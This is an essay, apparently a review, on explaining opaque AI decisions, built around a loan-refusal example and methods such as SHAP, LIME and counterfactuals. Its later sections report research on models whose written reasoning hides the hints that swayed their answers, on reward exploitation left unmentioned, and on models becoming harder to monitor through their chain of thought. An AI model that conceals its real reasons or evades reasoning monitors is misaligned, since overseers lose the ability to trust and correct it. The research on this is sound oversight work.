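| Why does it do that? | Computational | Which facts about borrowers does the score reflect? | Executors, examiners, decision subjects, data subjects |
| How does it do it? | Algorithmic | By what steps does it get from the form to the score? | Creators |
| Where does it happen? | Implementational | Which machines store and process the data? | Creators, and sometimes examiners, decision subjects and data subjects |

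The sum 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7) illustrates the difference between "what" and "how". One method works out the brackets first: 2 − 3 is −1, adding 7 gives 6, and 5 − 6 is −1. Another removes the brackets and works from left to right: 5 − 2 is 3, adding 3 gives 6, and 6 − 7 is −1. Both methods do the same thing (the "what") through different steps (the "how"). Zednik describes research that compared a neural network's internal states with the running totals each method would produce, and found that the states fitted the left-to-right method better.

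Zednik uses "why-question" to mean a question about what in the world a system's behaviour corresponds to. He retells a story, probably untrue, about a network trained to distinguish friendly tanks from enemy ones. It labelled the photographs correctly, but all the friendly tanks were photographed in sunshine and all the enemy tanks under cloud, so the network was detecting the weather. Someone has to compare the system with the world to discover this.

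Zednik matches questions to roles too neatly. Zednik gives what-questions mainly to operators, but an applicant who asks whether £4,000 less debt would have led to approval is also asking what the system does with different inputs. Zednik's "why" also leaves out the justification that many applicants want. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out in *Artificial intelligence explainability* that technical methods can't supply this justification, so it has to come from the people who chose the data and trained the model.

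### Four people ask about one refusal

Suppose the lender with five thousand decision trees asks applicants for the date they moved to their present address. One applicant has lived in the same house since birth and leaves the box blank. The software replaces blanks with today's date, so the model treats the applicant as someone who has just moved. The applicant scores 605, below the required 620, so the lender refuses the loan. With the right information, the score would have been 630.

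A rejected loan applicant wants to know why the lender refused the loan rather than granting it, so that they can get the decision changed or do better next time. A short answer is enough: "Our records show that you moved recently. Without this record, we would have approved your application. If the record is wrong, please send us proof of your address." An applicant who has not moved will spot the mistake immediately.

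The loan officer approved someone with the same income and debts last week, and wants to know why this applicant's score is lower. The officer has to decide whether to overrule the model, so they need to know that the recorded move accounts for the difference and that the model ignores this applicant's savings. They also need the model's track record. If one in ten borrowers who scored between 620 and 640 failed to repay, an applicant who scores 605 is probably still unlikely to default. Nyrup and Robinson describe a hospital with similar needs. Doctors using a model that detected sepsis wanted to know what data it used, how it had been tested and which decisions it was meant to support. They didn't want it to explain the cause of the illness, because the treatment would be the same.

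After several complaints, a developer asks why the system records a move for people who have never moved. The developer wants to fix the error, and the answer is the line of code that fills in blanks. The trees are working as intended, so a detailed explanation of the model would lead the developer to look in the wrong place.

An auditor notices that the lender refuses 26% of applicants from one ethnic group and 20% of other applicants with similar incomes and debts, and asks why. In this example, families in that group more often stay in one house for generations, so they leave the date blank more often. When the auditor corrects the blanks and reruns the same applications, the gap falls from six percentage points to one. The auditor needs to decide whether the lender is discriminating, so an adequate answer has to cover thousands of decisions and address the remaining one-point gap.

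These people ask different kinds of questions. *GFGE* (2026) lists requests for a reason, a contrast, a hypothetical outcome, a feasible change and a global pattern. The applicant mainly needs a hypothetical outcome, the officer a contrast and the auditor a global pattern.

Most of them couldn't use each other's answers. The line of code identifies the fault more precisely than the applicant's letter does, but the applicant might not realise it had anything to do with their form. The applicant couldn't learn from the auditor's percentages whether their own refusal was a mistake, since the lender would have refused most of the 26% anyway. The applicant's letter would mislead the loan officer, who has no reason to doubt the recorded move and might think it a fair ground for refusal. The auditor could read a thousand such letters without learning that one group received more of them than another,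 because the letters don't mention ethnicity.

Developers have often overlooked such differences. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) recalls the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs that applied rules collected from specialists. These programs could print a record of every rule they had used, but developers often found the records hard to interpret, and users found them largely unintelligible. The paper adds that developers, theorists and ethicists write most of the literature on explainable AI, and that users generally don't contribute.

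### Does any satisfying story count?

An explanation can satisfy its audience without being true, so satisfying the audience is not enough to make it good. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that they have too many credit cards. This sounds sensible and the applicant doesn't complain, even though it is false.

Under explanatory pragmatism, we can reject this letter because an explanation must let its audience draw the right inferences. The applicant is satisfied with the letter and wrongly infers from it that closing some cards will help. They close two, apply again and are refused again, so the letter has defeated their purpose.

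Nyrup and Robinson consider a harder case, in which a model predicts that a patient will not wake from a coma and the relatives ask why. If the relatives believe in astrology, and the only purpose is to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, true or not, Nyrup and Robinson accept that an account of the stars would be a good explanation. But they argue that this is almost never the only purpose, because the relatives normally need the story to be accurate too. They add that giving people only a comforting story is paternalistic and may be manipulative. Still, they do not make truth part of the definition, because they want to leave room for debate about unusual cases, such as a dying patient for whom a meaningful story might matter more.

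Achinstein's distinction supports a stricter rule, that an explanation must be correct as well as suited to its audience. This rule is better for decisions about loans, jobs or benefits, because the organisation that writes the explanation often gains if people don't challenge the decision, and so has a motive to choose an undemanding purpose. Nyrup and Robinson can answer that critics can judge the letter by a more demanding purpose. But the lender could still call its false letter good in its own discussions, and the applicant would still have closed two credit cards without any benefit.

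A true explanation doesn't have to be complete. Ordish and colleagues borrow the philosopher Peter Railton's idea of an ideal explanatory text, which would contain every fact and law relevant to an event. Nobody could read such a text, so explainers choose the parts their audience needs, and leaving out the rest isn't lying. Approximations are harder to judge. Ordish and colleagues suggest asking whether a simplified account of a complex model contains statistically relevant information, rather than whether it is true or false. That may be enough for a developer who wants to know what a model generally relies on, but it isn't enough for an applicant whose case is an exception.

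Some recent work objects to judging explanations by faithfulness alone. *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) argues that they must also fit users' goals and the decisions they face. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) warns that some explanations match the model but nobody can use them, while others are easy to understand but have little to do with what the model did. A lender can discover the first problem by asking applicants what they understood. To discover the second, someone has to check the letter against the model, because an applicant who believes the story about credit cards will report that the letter was clear.

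## Which explanations of an opaque model can be given, and are they true to it?

An explanation of a black box can sound right but be wrong, and the reader usually can't check it. The simplest way to avoid this is to use a model that people can understand directly. Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that courts, hospitals and lenders should use interpretable models for decisions that seriously affect people, instead of adding post-hoc explanations to opaque ones.

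Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the black box, and argues that such explanations "must be wrong". If the imitation matched the black box in every case, the lender could use the imitation instead. An imitation that doesn't match will, like Vredenburgh's approximate rules, misdescribe some decisions, and nobody who reads a single letter can tell whether it is false.

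Rudin's main example is COMPAS, the secret program for estimating the risk of reoffending, which needs more than 130 facts about each person. Rudin points out that if staff mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the forms will contain an error. (With 130 independent entries, about 73% would.) Rudin compares COMPAS with a three-rule model that the CORELS algorithm learned from Florida records. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from one Florida county, the three rules and COMPAS had similar rates of each kind of error.

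Short lists of rules are hard to find. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

(share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the accuracy its users would give up to have one rule fewer. If λ is 0.01, a fourth rule has to correct at least 1% of the cases to earn its place. A computer that tried every possible list might never finish, so the designers of CORELS proved theorems that let it skip most of them. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

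Rudin suspects that profit keeps black boxes in use, because a company that charges for each prediction has little to sell once everyone can read the rules. She suggests forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are at the same task.

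### How much accuracy does an interpretable model cost?

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The claim is mainly about data in tables, with meaningful variables such as income and debt. When a team that included Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on the same fixed data. The team gained much more by reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought large gains in image recognition, where an interpretable model is also harder to define.

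Early tests of whether opaque models are more accurate than interpretable ones gave mixed results. According to *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), Johansson and colleagues compared models on 16 tasks from drug research and found that opaque models were more accurate, but that using an interpretable one caused only a limited loss of accuracy. In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues trained models to predict which Portuguese pupils would fail and which houses in an American county would sell for at least $645,000. On each task, the best opaque model and the best interpretable one were both right in 88% or 89% of cases.

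The gap was wider on a measure closer to how a tax office would use the housing model. Bell and colleagues assumed that inspectors could visit only a quarter of the houses, so they checked what share of each model's top-ranked quarter was really that expensive. The best opaque model scored 85% and the best interpretable one 78%. On the pupils, the two kinds of model tied on this measure too.

Interpretable models have improved since Rudin wrote. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) tested seven kinds of additive model, like the pneumonia model that doctors could correct, against seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *XNNTab* (2025) introduces a neural network that its developers class as fully interpretable. In its tests on seven datasets, XGBoost,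 a popular model made of many decision trees, beat the best interpretable model six times, usually by two points or less on a 100-point scale but once by more than six. Plain logistic regression performed very poorly on three of the seven.

The choice of interpretable model matters. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Some methods were consistently better than others at predicting quantities. For sorting cases into two classes, such as "will repay" and "won't repay", no method was reliably best, and the characteristics of a dataset gave little help in choosing one. A lender that finds one simple model inaccurate therefore can't assume the others would be too. The methods that searched for very small models took much longer to train.

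*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant recent test for lenders. It compares 33 methods on 14 sets of loan records. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, logistic regression, long the industry's standard for comparison, rated the defaulter as riskier about 71% of the time. CatBoost, another model made of many trees, did so 75% of the time. TabPFN-3 had the highest score, 76%, and beat logistic regression on all 14 datasets. It is a large network that its developers train once on artificial data, and it then makes predictions from a lender's past loans without further training.

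These results count against the old claim that logistic regression does about as well as any other method, at least in lending. They are weaker evidence about interpretable models in general, because Baesens and colleagues did not include the newer additive models. The ranking also depends on what a lender needs. TabPFN-3 underestimated the overall default rate in every dataset, by 1.4 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was almost exactly right on average. When the researchers removed defaulters until only one borrower in 400 defaulted, logistic regression overtook CatBoost.

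Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, argue that many trade-offs of this kind are not real. They count a trade-off as real only if no available model can achieve both goals and the choice is a hard one, with each option better in some way. They think that in certain settings, people can resolve the question without moral judgements by specifying exactly where and why they will use a model. That seems right if an additive model is as accurate as the black box. But if it is less accurate, the lender still faces a moral choice between giving explanations and avoiding extra mistakes, and the applicants who suffer from the mistakes may not be the ones who benefit from the explanations. Either way, the lender has to try the interpretable models first, as Rudin's weaker proposal would require.

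Bell and colleagues also questioned whether people understand interpretable models better than opaque ones. They had 336 people working in education or property use one model of each kind, predict each model's output for a case, and name the feature that mattered most to it. Participants did about equally well with both kinds, and found the interpretable models more confusing. Those who saw a decision tree often named the feature at the top of the diagram, even when another mattered more.

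Everyone in the study received a summary of how important each feature was to the model overall, so the results don't mean that people understood the black boxes unaided. The tasks also didn't involve looking for faults. A school administrator may be able to predict a model's decisions from a short summary and still miss a rule as dangerous as the one about asthma. But the study does show that giving someone a readable model isn't the same as explaining it to them.

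### Dividing the lost points

A lender that keeps its black-box model needs a way to explain it afterwards. The main methods are easiest to compare on a model small enough to check by hand. Suppose every applicant starts at 700 points and needs at least 620 to get a loan. The model subtracts 40 points for low income alone and 20 for high debt alone, but 140 in total when an applicant has both. It always subtracts 10 for a recent move. An applicant with all three features scores 700 − 140 − 10 = 550, so the lender refuses the loan.

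How many of the 150 lost points we attribute to income depends on the order in which we add the features, and nothing in the model makes one order more correct than the other. If we start with an applicant who has none of the features, low income takes away 40 points when we add it first and 120 when we add it after high debt.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved a similar problem in 1953, when he proposed a way to divide a team's earnings among members who are worth more together than apart. The solution is to go through every order in which the members could join, note how much each one adds on joining, and take the average. In machine learning, the features of a case take the place of the team's members. The share of feature i is

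φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum covers every group S of features without i, including the empty group. The quantity v(S) is the number of points lost by someone who has only the features in S, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

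For income, the groups are nothing, debt, the move, and debt with the move:

⅓ × 40 + ⅙ × 120 + ⅙ × 40 + ⅓ × 120 = 80

The same calculation gives 60 points to debt and 10 to the move. The shares add up to 150, the full number of points lost. Shapley proved that his formula is the only rule that always divides up the whole total, gives nothing to a member who never makes a difference, gives interchangeable members equal shares, and, when two problems are combined, gives each member the sum of their separate shares. This proof is much of the appeal of SHAP, which uses the formula.

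The shares also depend on the baseline, the case the method compares the applicant to. Suppose the baseline is a low-income applicant with neither high debt nor a recent move. That person scores 660, so there are 110 lost points to explain. Debt now gets 100 of them, the move gets 10, and income gets none, because both applicants have the same income.

Both divisions are correct. One explains why the applicant scored lower than someone with no such problems, and the other explains why they scored lower than other people on low incomes. In practice, SHAP usually compares a case with the average of many others. If some of those others have none of the features and the rest have only a low income, income gets the largest share as long as fewer than one in six have a low income. Above that proportion, debt gets the largest share. The lender chooses the comparison group, so it can change the main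 reason in the letter without changing the model.

A zero is especially easy to misread. Without the low income, the applicant would score 670 and get the loan, but if their letter gives income no points, they could reasonably conclude that earning more won't help.

### The smallest change that reverses the decision

A counterfactual explanation avoids this confusion by telling the applicant what would have had to differ. To find one, the lender's software searches for an altered application x′ that

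minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ 620

where x is the real application, f is the model's score, and d measures how far apart two applications are. If d simply counts the facts that change, the software can start by changing one at a time. Removing the high debt gives 650 points, and removing the low income gives 670, so either would reverse the refusal. Removing the move gives only 560.

The lender now has two equally small changes and needs a reason to mention one rather than the other. It could redefine d to measure changes in pounds. If the applicant would have to pay off £4,000 to leave the high-debt category, or earn £6,000 more a year to leave the low-income one, the software would recommend paying off the debt. But an applicant who is about to start a better-paid job would find the change in income easier. Rudin objects that, with counterfactual explanations, the smallest change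 may vary from person to person, and the facts that determine it are often not in the database.

A counterfactual explanation such as "Without the high debt, you would have scored 650" can be perfectly faithful to the model, and the lender can check it by rerunning the model, as Buijsman noted. Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong doesn't apply here, because such a statement can be true of the model without being a substitute for it.

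The sentence still omits that high debt lowers the applicant's score so much only because their income is low, and that a higher income would also have been enough. It also doesn't guarantee a future loan. If the lender raises its cut-off to 660 while the applicant is paying off the debt, 650 points will no longer be enough.

Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, give an example where a counterfactual would be more useful than a feature attribution. A lender sends a rejected applicant a list of the 100 most important features, although an extra $200 of income would have been enough for approval.

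### A simple model of nearby cases

Sometimes people want to know more than one change that would reverse a model's decision, but don't need an explanation of the whole model. A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complex one for cases similar to a particular person's. The best-known method for building one is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016. "Model-agnostic" means that it works on any model that someone can run.

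LIME makes many altered copies of an application and runs the black box on each. It gives more weight to the copies that are most like the original, and then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the scores. In symbols, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ w(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where z is an altered copy, w(z) is its weight, f(z) is the black box's score for it, and Ω(g) is a penalty for making g complicated. The explanation consists of the numbers in g.

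Suppose the lender fits a surrogate to only four cases: the applicant with 550 points and the three copies that differ from it by one feature. The result is

g = 780 − 120 (low income) − 100 (high debt) − 10 (recent move)

This matches all four scores. With three yes-or-no features there are eight possible applicants, and the surrogate is also right about two of the others. But it gives anyone with neither low income nor high debt 80 points too many. If the lender instead fits a surrogate to all eight applicants and weights them equally, it gets

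g = 720 − 80 (low income) − 60 (high debt) − 10 (recent move)

which is wrong by 20 points for everyone. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, describes the general problem: a local approximation is accurate only for one "slice" of a model, and people who want a larger slice have to accept a more complicated approximation or a less informative one. Mittelstadt suggests treating these approximations as tools for finding explanations, instead of calling them explanations themselves.

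Both surrogates approve and refuse exactly the same applicants as the lender's model, so an auditor who only counted matching decisions would give each a perfect mark. Yet their penalties for a low income differ by 40 points, and neither captures the most important fact about the model, which is that low income and high debt are much worse together than separately. Matching the black box's decisions is therefore weak evidence that a surrogate is faithful to it.

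Rudin thinks that a mistake of this kind affected the debate about COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, included race among its features, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Race is correlated with age and criminal record in the data, so a simple model could use race to imitate a program that doesn't use it. A surrogate may therefore use features that the original doesn't. The COMPAS scores could still be unfair, since a program can treat groups unequally without using race.

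### Testing an explanation against the model

A feature attribution is harder to check than a counterfactual explanation, because "income was responsible for 80 points" isn't a prediction about any single case. A common test is to remove the features that the method ranks highest and see whether the score changes more than when other features are removed. In the example, removing the low income adds 120 points, removing the high debt adds 100 and removing the move adds 10. The Shapley values that start from an applicant with none of these features rank them in the same order.

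The test's weakness is that someone has to decide what counts as removing a feature. If the tester replaces the applicant's income with that of the low-income comparison case, the score doesn't move, and the test appears to confirm that income is irrelevant. An attribution can pass because the tester used the same baseline as the attribution. Removing features can also create impossible applicants. If a tester deletes someone's debts but leaves their monthly debt repayments, the model has to score an application unlike any in its training data, and the score may reveal little about how the model treats real applications.

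Researchers test saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced a network, differently, by checking whether the map changes when the network is untrained. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that some methods produced convincing maps even for untrained networks. Such maps can't show what a network learned, and may only trace the outlines of objects. In a related example from Rudin, the map meant to explain why a network labels a picture a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the map for labelling it a transverse flute. Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, so readers don't notice the similarity.

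Researchers can also test whether explanations reveal a known fault. Rudin describes a network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, a sign of the equipment used rather than of any disease, and says that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed the problem. This may overestimate post-hoc methods, since Adebayo and colleagues reported in 2022 that explanations may fail to reveal when a model relies on such a misleading pattern. Rudin is more convincing in saying that someone with a faulty black box and a faulty explanation has two models to repair.

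### When explanations disagree

Two methods can give different explanations of the same decision. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in 2022. They interviewed data scientists and then compared six post-hoc methods on four datasets. The methods often differed on which features mattered most and in what order. Data scientists who had to choose between conflicting explanations often relied on improvised rules of thumb.

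The applicant with 550 points shows how easily this happens:

| Method | Low income | High debt | Recent move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, compared with an applicant who has none of the features | 80 | 60 | 10 |
| Shapley values, compared with an applicant who has only a low income | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Surrogate fitted to the applicant and three close copies | 120 | 100 | 10 |
| Surrogate fitted equally to all eight possible applicants | 80 | 60 | 10 |
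| Score after removing this feature alone | 670, approved | 650, approved | 560, refused |

The arithmetic is correct and the model's workings are fully known, so the rows differ only because they answer different questions. More computing power would not remove the differences. The lender can address them only by saying which question it has answered, with a statement such as "Compared with applicants who have none of these problems, you lost 80 points for low income." The last row would still be more useful to an applicant who wants to know how to get the loan. A developer would need to know that low income and high debt together lower the score by 80 points more than the sum of their separate effects, which none of the rows shows directly.

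Other disagreements are estimation errors. An exact Shapley calculation needs only eight scores for three features, but it can need more than a billion for 30. Shortcuts exist for some models, including decision trees. For others, the software usually estimates the shares from a random sample. Martens and colleagues describe a lender that runs SHAP twice on the same application, with the same model, and gets two different sets of important features because the random samples were different. A larger sample would reduce this problem. Until the results are stable, the lender should not tell an applicant that either list contains the reasons for the refusal.

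### Are imperfect explanations worth having?

Martens and colleagues (2025) warn that bad explanations can cause harm and may create an illusion of accountability. In one of their examples, a lender's explanation mentions "employment stability", which the model doesn't use. People may accept such an explanation because it fits what they already believe about credit, and then follow the system's advice when it is wrong.

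Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring defend these methods against earlier critics, including Rudin, in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025). They accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate what a model does, but deny that this makes them useless. They repeat the point that people's accounts of their own reasoning are often inaccurate too, and add that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. An approximate explanation can still help a doctor predict how a system's output would change if the patient's data were different, and one 2021 experiment found that explanations did help with such predictions.

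Hatherley and colleagues' strongest evidence is a 2024 study in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in X-rays with the help of an AI system. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system also highlighted the areas that had influenced it. Experts in the study who saw explanations were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that explanations made teams of people and AI perform worse in some other studies. They recommend post-hoc explanations as one tool among several, along with information about how reliable a system is and who built it.

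The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, because Martens and colleagues also think explanations can be vital. It matters most whether the person who receives an imperfect explanation can check it against something else. A radiologist can look for a lesion in the highlighted part of an X-ray, and may lose a few seconds if the highlighting is wrong. A loan applicant who reads that the problem was "employment stability" has nothing to check it against, and might turn down a better job to stay in the old one.

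Approximate explanations are easier to justify when they are given to experts who have evidence of their own than when they are given to the people a decision is about. A lender can do better by giving applicants a counterfactual explanation that it has checked against the model.

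## Can a language model explain itself?

A lender could also hand its decisions to a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which responds to text with more text. Suppose the model reads an application and its attached letter, and replies "Refuse". When the applicant asks why, it answers, "Your debts are high for your income, and you moved recently." A set of decision trees can't answer questions this way. But a fluent answer may still be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't match how the model reached its decision.

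A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it runs the text so far through many layers of arithmetic to calculate a probability for every possible next token. If a model refuses a loan and then explains why, the refusal comes from one such calculation and the explanation from many later ones. Training makes the model good at continuing text as people would and at giving replies that people rate highly. Its training texts include many explanations of refused loans, so it can produce a typical one. But ordinary training doesn't compare the explanation with the calculation it is supposed to describe.

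The lender could see the problem by pasting a refusal made by its five thousand trees into a conversation, as if the language model had made it, and asking for the reason. The model might well write the same sentence about debts and income, although it had no part in the decision. That sentence would describe why lenders usually refuse people, which may not be why this lender refused the applicant.

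Self-explanations can be true. The debts may really have been decisive, and an October 2025 study listed in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where Anthropic publishes its research on the insides of models, found evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states. But an applicant can't tell whether a particular explanation came from introspection or from the model's knowledge of what such explanations look like.

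### Reasoning before the answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can affect the answer, unlike a reason given afterwards, because the model calculates each new token from everything already written. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 by writing "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, total 408". If someone changes 340 to 350 before the model reaches the total, and it then writes 418, the total depended on the written step. If it still writes 408, it either corrected for the error or calculated the answer another way.

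In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues ran tests like this on Claude, Anthropic's language model. They cut the model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and found that the answer depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that models could get the right answer even when their reasoning contained errors.

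Written reasoning is most likely to affect a model's answer on problems the model can't solve without it. A loan decision may not require it. The model could reach "Refuse" as soon as it has read the form, and then write three paragraphs of reasoning that had no effect on the decision.

### The hint test

Researchers can't compare the reasoning with the model's real reasons directly, because they don't know the real reasons. So they plant one:

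1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours C.
3. They keep only the cases where the model switched to the answer in the hint.
4. They check whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

If the model answered A before the hint and C after it, the hint probably caused the switch. If the model justifies C by chemistry alone, its reasoning leaves out that influence. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers for which the model acknowledges the hint in its reasoning.

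The best-known version of this experiment is *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. They put six kinds of hint into questions from two standard tests, one covering many school and university subjects and the other graduate-level science. Young (2026) recounts the results in *Lie to Me*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it to save space. Training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates a little and then stopped helping. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

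These rates are low, but models not trained to reason do worse. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a planted cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a non-reasoning DeepSeek model.

Young repeated the test on 12 newer or updated models whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not reliably better. It also depended on the hint:

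| What the hint claimed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The models were more likely to disclose that they had used a stolen answer than that ordinary social pressure had influenced them. If that pattern carries over to lending, models would be less likely to disclose the influences applicants would most want to know about, such as a foreign-sounding name or a clumsy letter, because these don't look like cheating.

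The exact percentages deserve little trust. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study, 59% in Chua and Evans's and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that the hints in *Lie to Me* were more explicit than Anthropic's, that DeepSeek may have updated the model, and that the judges of the reasoning used different criteria. The criteria matter a lot. For example, a model's reasoning might begin, "The professor says C, but let me work it out," and then give a bad argument for C. Young's first method initially accepted any mention of the hint, and gave an average of 82.6%. A stricter method, which required the reasoning to show that the answer depended on the hint, gave 69.7% for the same cases.

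A model can also pass the test and still give a misleading account, because the test checks for only one influence. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* cites an objection by Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how it works inside. They are right, but inconsistency is still good evidence that something is missing from the account. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also reports unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions, without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions. It may say "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, with a different argument each time.

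Users often see less than researchers do. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. The instructions told the models to select one answer and didn't ask for reasons, so Young reads too much into the gap in concluding that the models suppress the information. Still, a person who sees only the final answer misses that information.

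A lender could run the same test on its own model by submitting a thousand applications twice, changing only the applicant's name, and reading the model's reasoning wherever the decision changed. If 30 decisions changed and the name appeared in the reasoning for only two of them, the lender would know that the name affected decisions and that it couldn't rely on the model's reasoning to show this.

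### Reasoning that nobody can see

Safety researchers instead read chains of thought to catch a model doing something harmful, so they don't need the reasoning to be completely faithful. If a model writes "I'll delete the failing tests", they can catch the problem even if the rest of its reasoning is a poor account of what it computed. Researchers call a model monitorable to the extent that someone can catch such behaviour.

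In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little ability to change what their written reasoning showed when told to, which gave some reason to trust that reasoning more than a polished answer. By November the outlook was worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models better at predicting text also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and that some kinds of training can make the written reasoning easier for a model to control. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without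 visible reasoning.

Developers may be able to slow this down. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. The training made three deliberately degraded models easier to monitor and helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models that had not been degraded. But reasoning that predicts the output well could still leave out part of what caused it, and no such training can make a model write down steps it doesn't need to write.

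### Reading the network itself

The alternative is to ignore what the model writes about itself and examine the network. Researchers can already follow a network's arithmetic exactly, and mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find out why that arithmetic produces the behaviour they see. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes Nelson Elhage and colleagues, who compared this work to turning a compiled program back into source code that people can read.

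Much of the work concerns neurons. For each token, a neuron calculates a single number, its activation. It multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that activation and adds the result to a running total that later layers use:

x ← x + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

Here x is the running total, a₁ is the first neuron's activation and w₁ is its fixed list. To find out what a neuron does, researchers collect passages that give it a high activation and guess what the passages have in common. Then they set the activation to zero and see how the output changes. They can piece together a circuit that performs a recognisable task by tracing which neurons affect which others.

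For years, explaining single neurons looked hopeless because many of them responded to unrelated things. In a well-known example, one neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with fewer neurons than concepts uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore trained a second model to separate the concepts and studied that model instead. But the second model only approximates the original, which is also the drawback of explaining a lender's model with a surrogate.

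Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the original evidence for superposition but now thinks it was misread. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he blames weak tools and a flaw in InceptionV1's design. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, almost every neuron in the network's last layer became easy to interpret. The cat-and-car neuron was apparently responding to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article.

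Cammarata argues that most other apparent mixtures are related meanings that grew out of each other. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The neuron would look like a random mixture to someone who examined it only at the end of training.

Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% depends on which activations are considered weak enough to ignore and on what counts as one job.

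Goodfire's follow-up is more rigorous but covers only one model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of neurons and gave them to another model, which predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. The comparison passages were random text, which made the task easier than distinguishing passages on similar subjects. The team also found some neurons that mix concepts.

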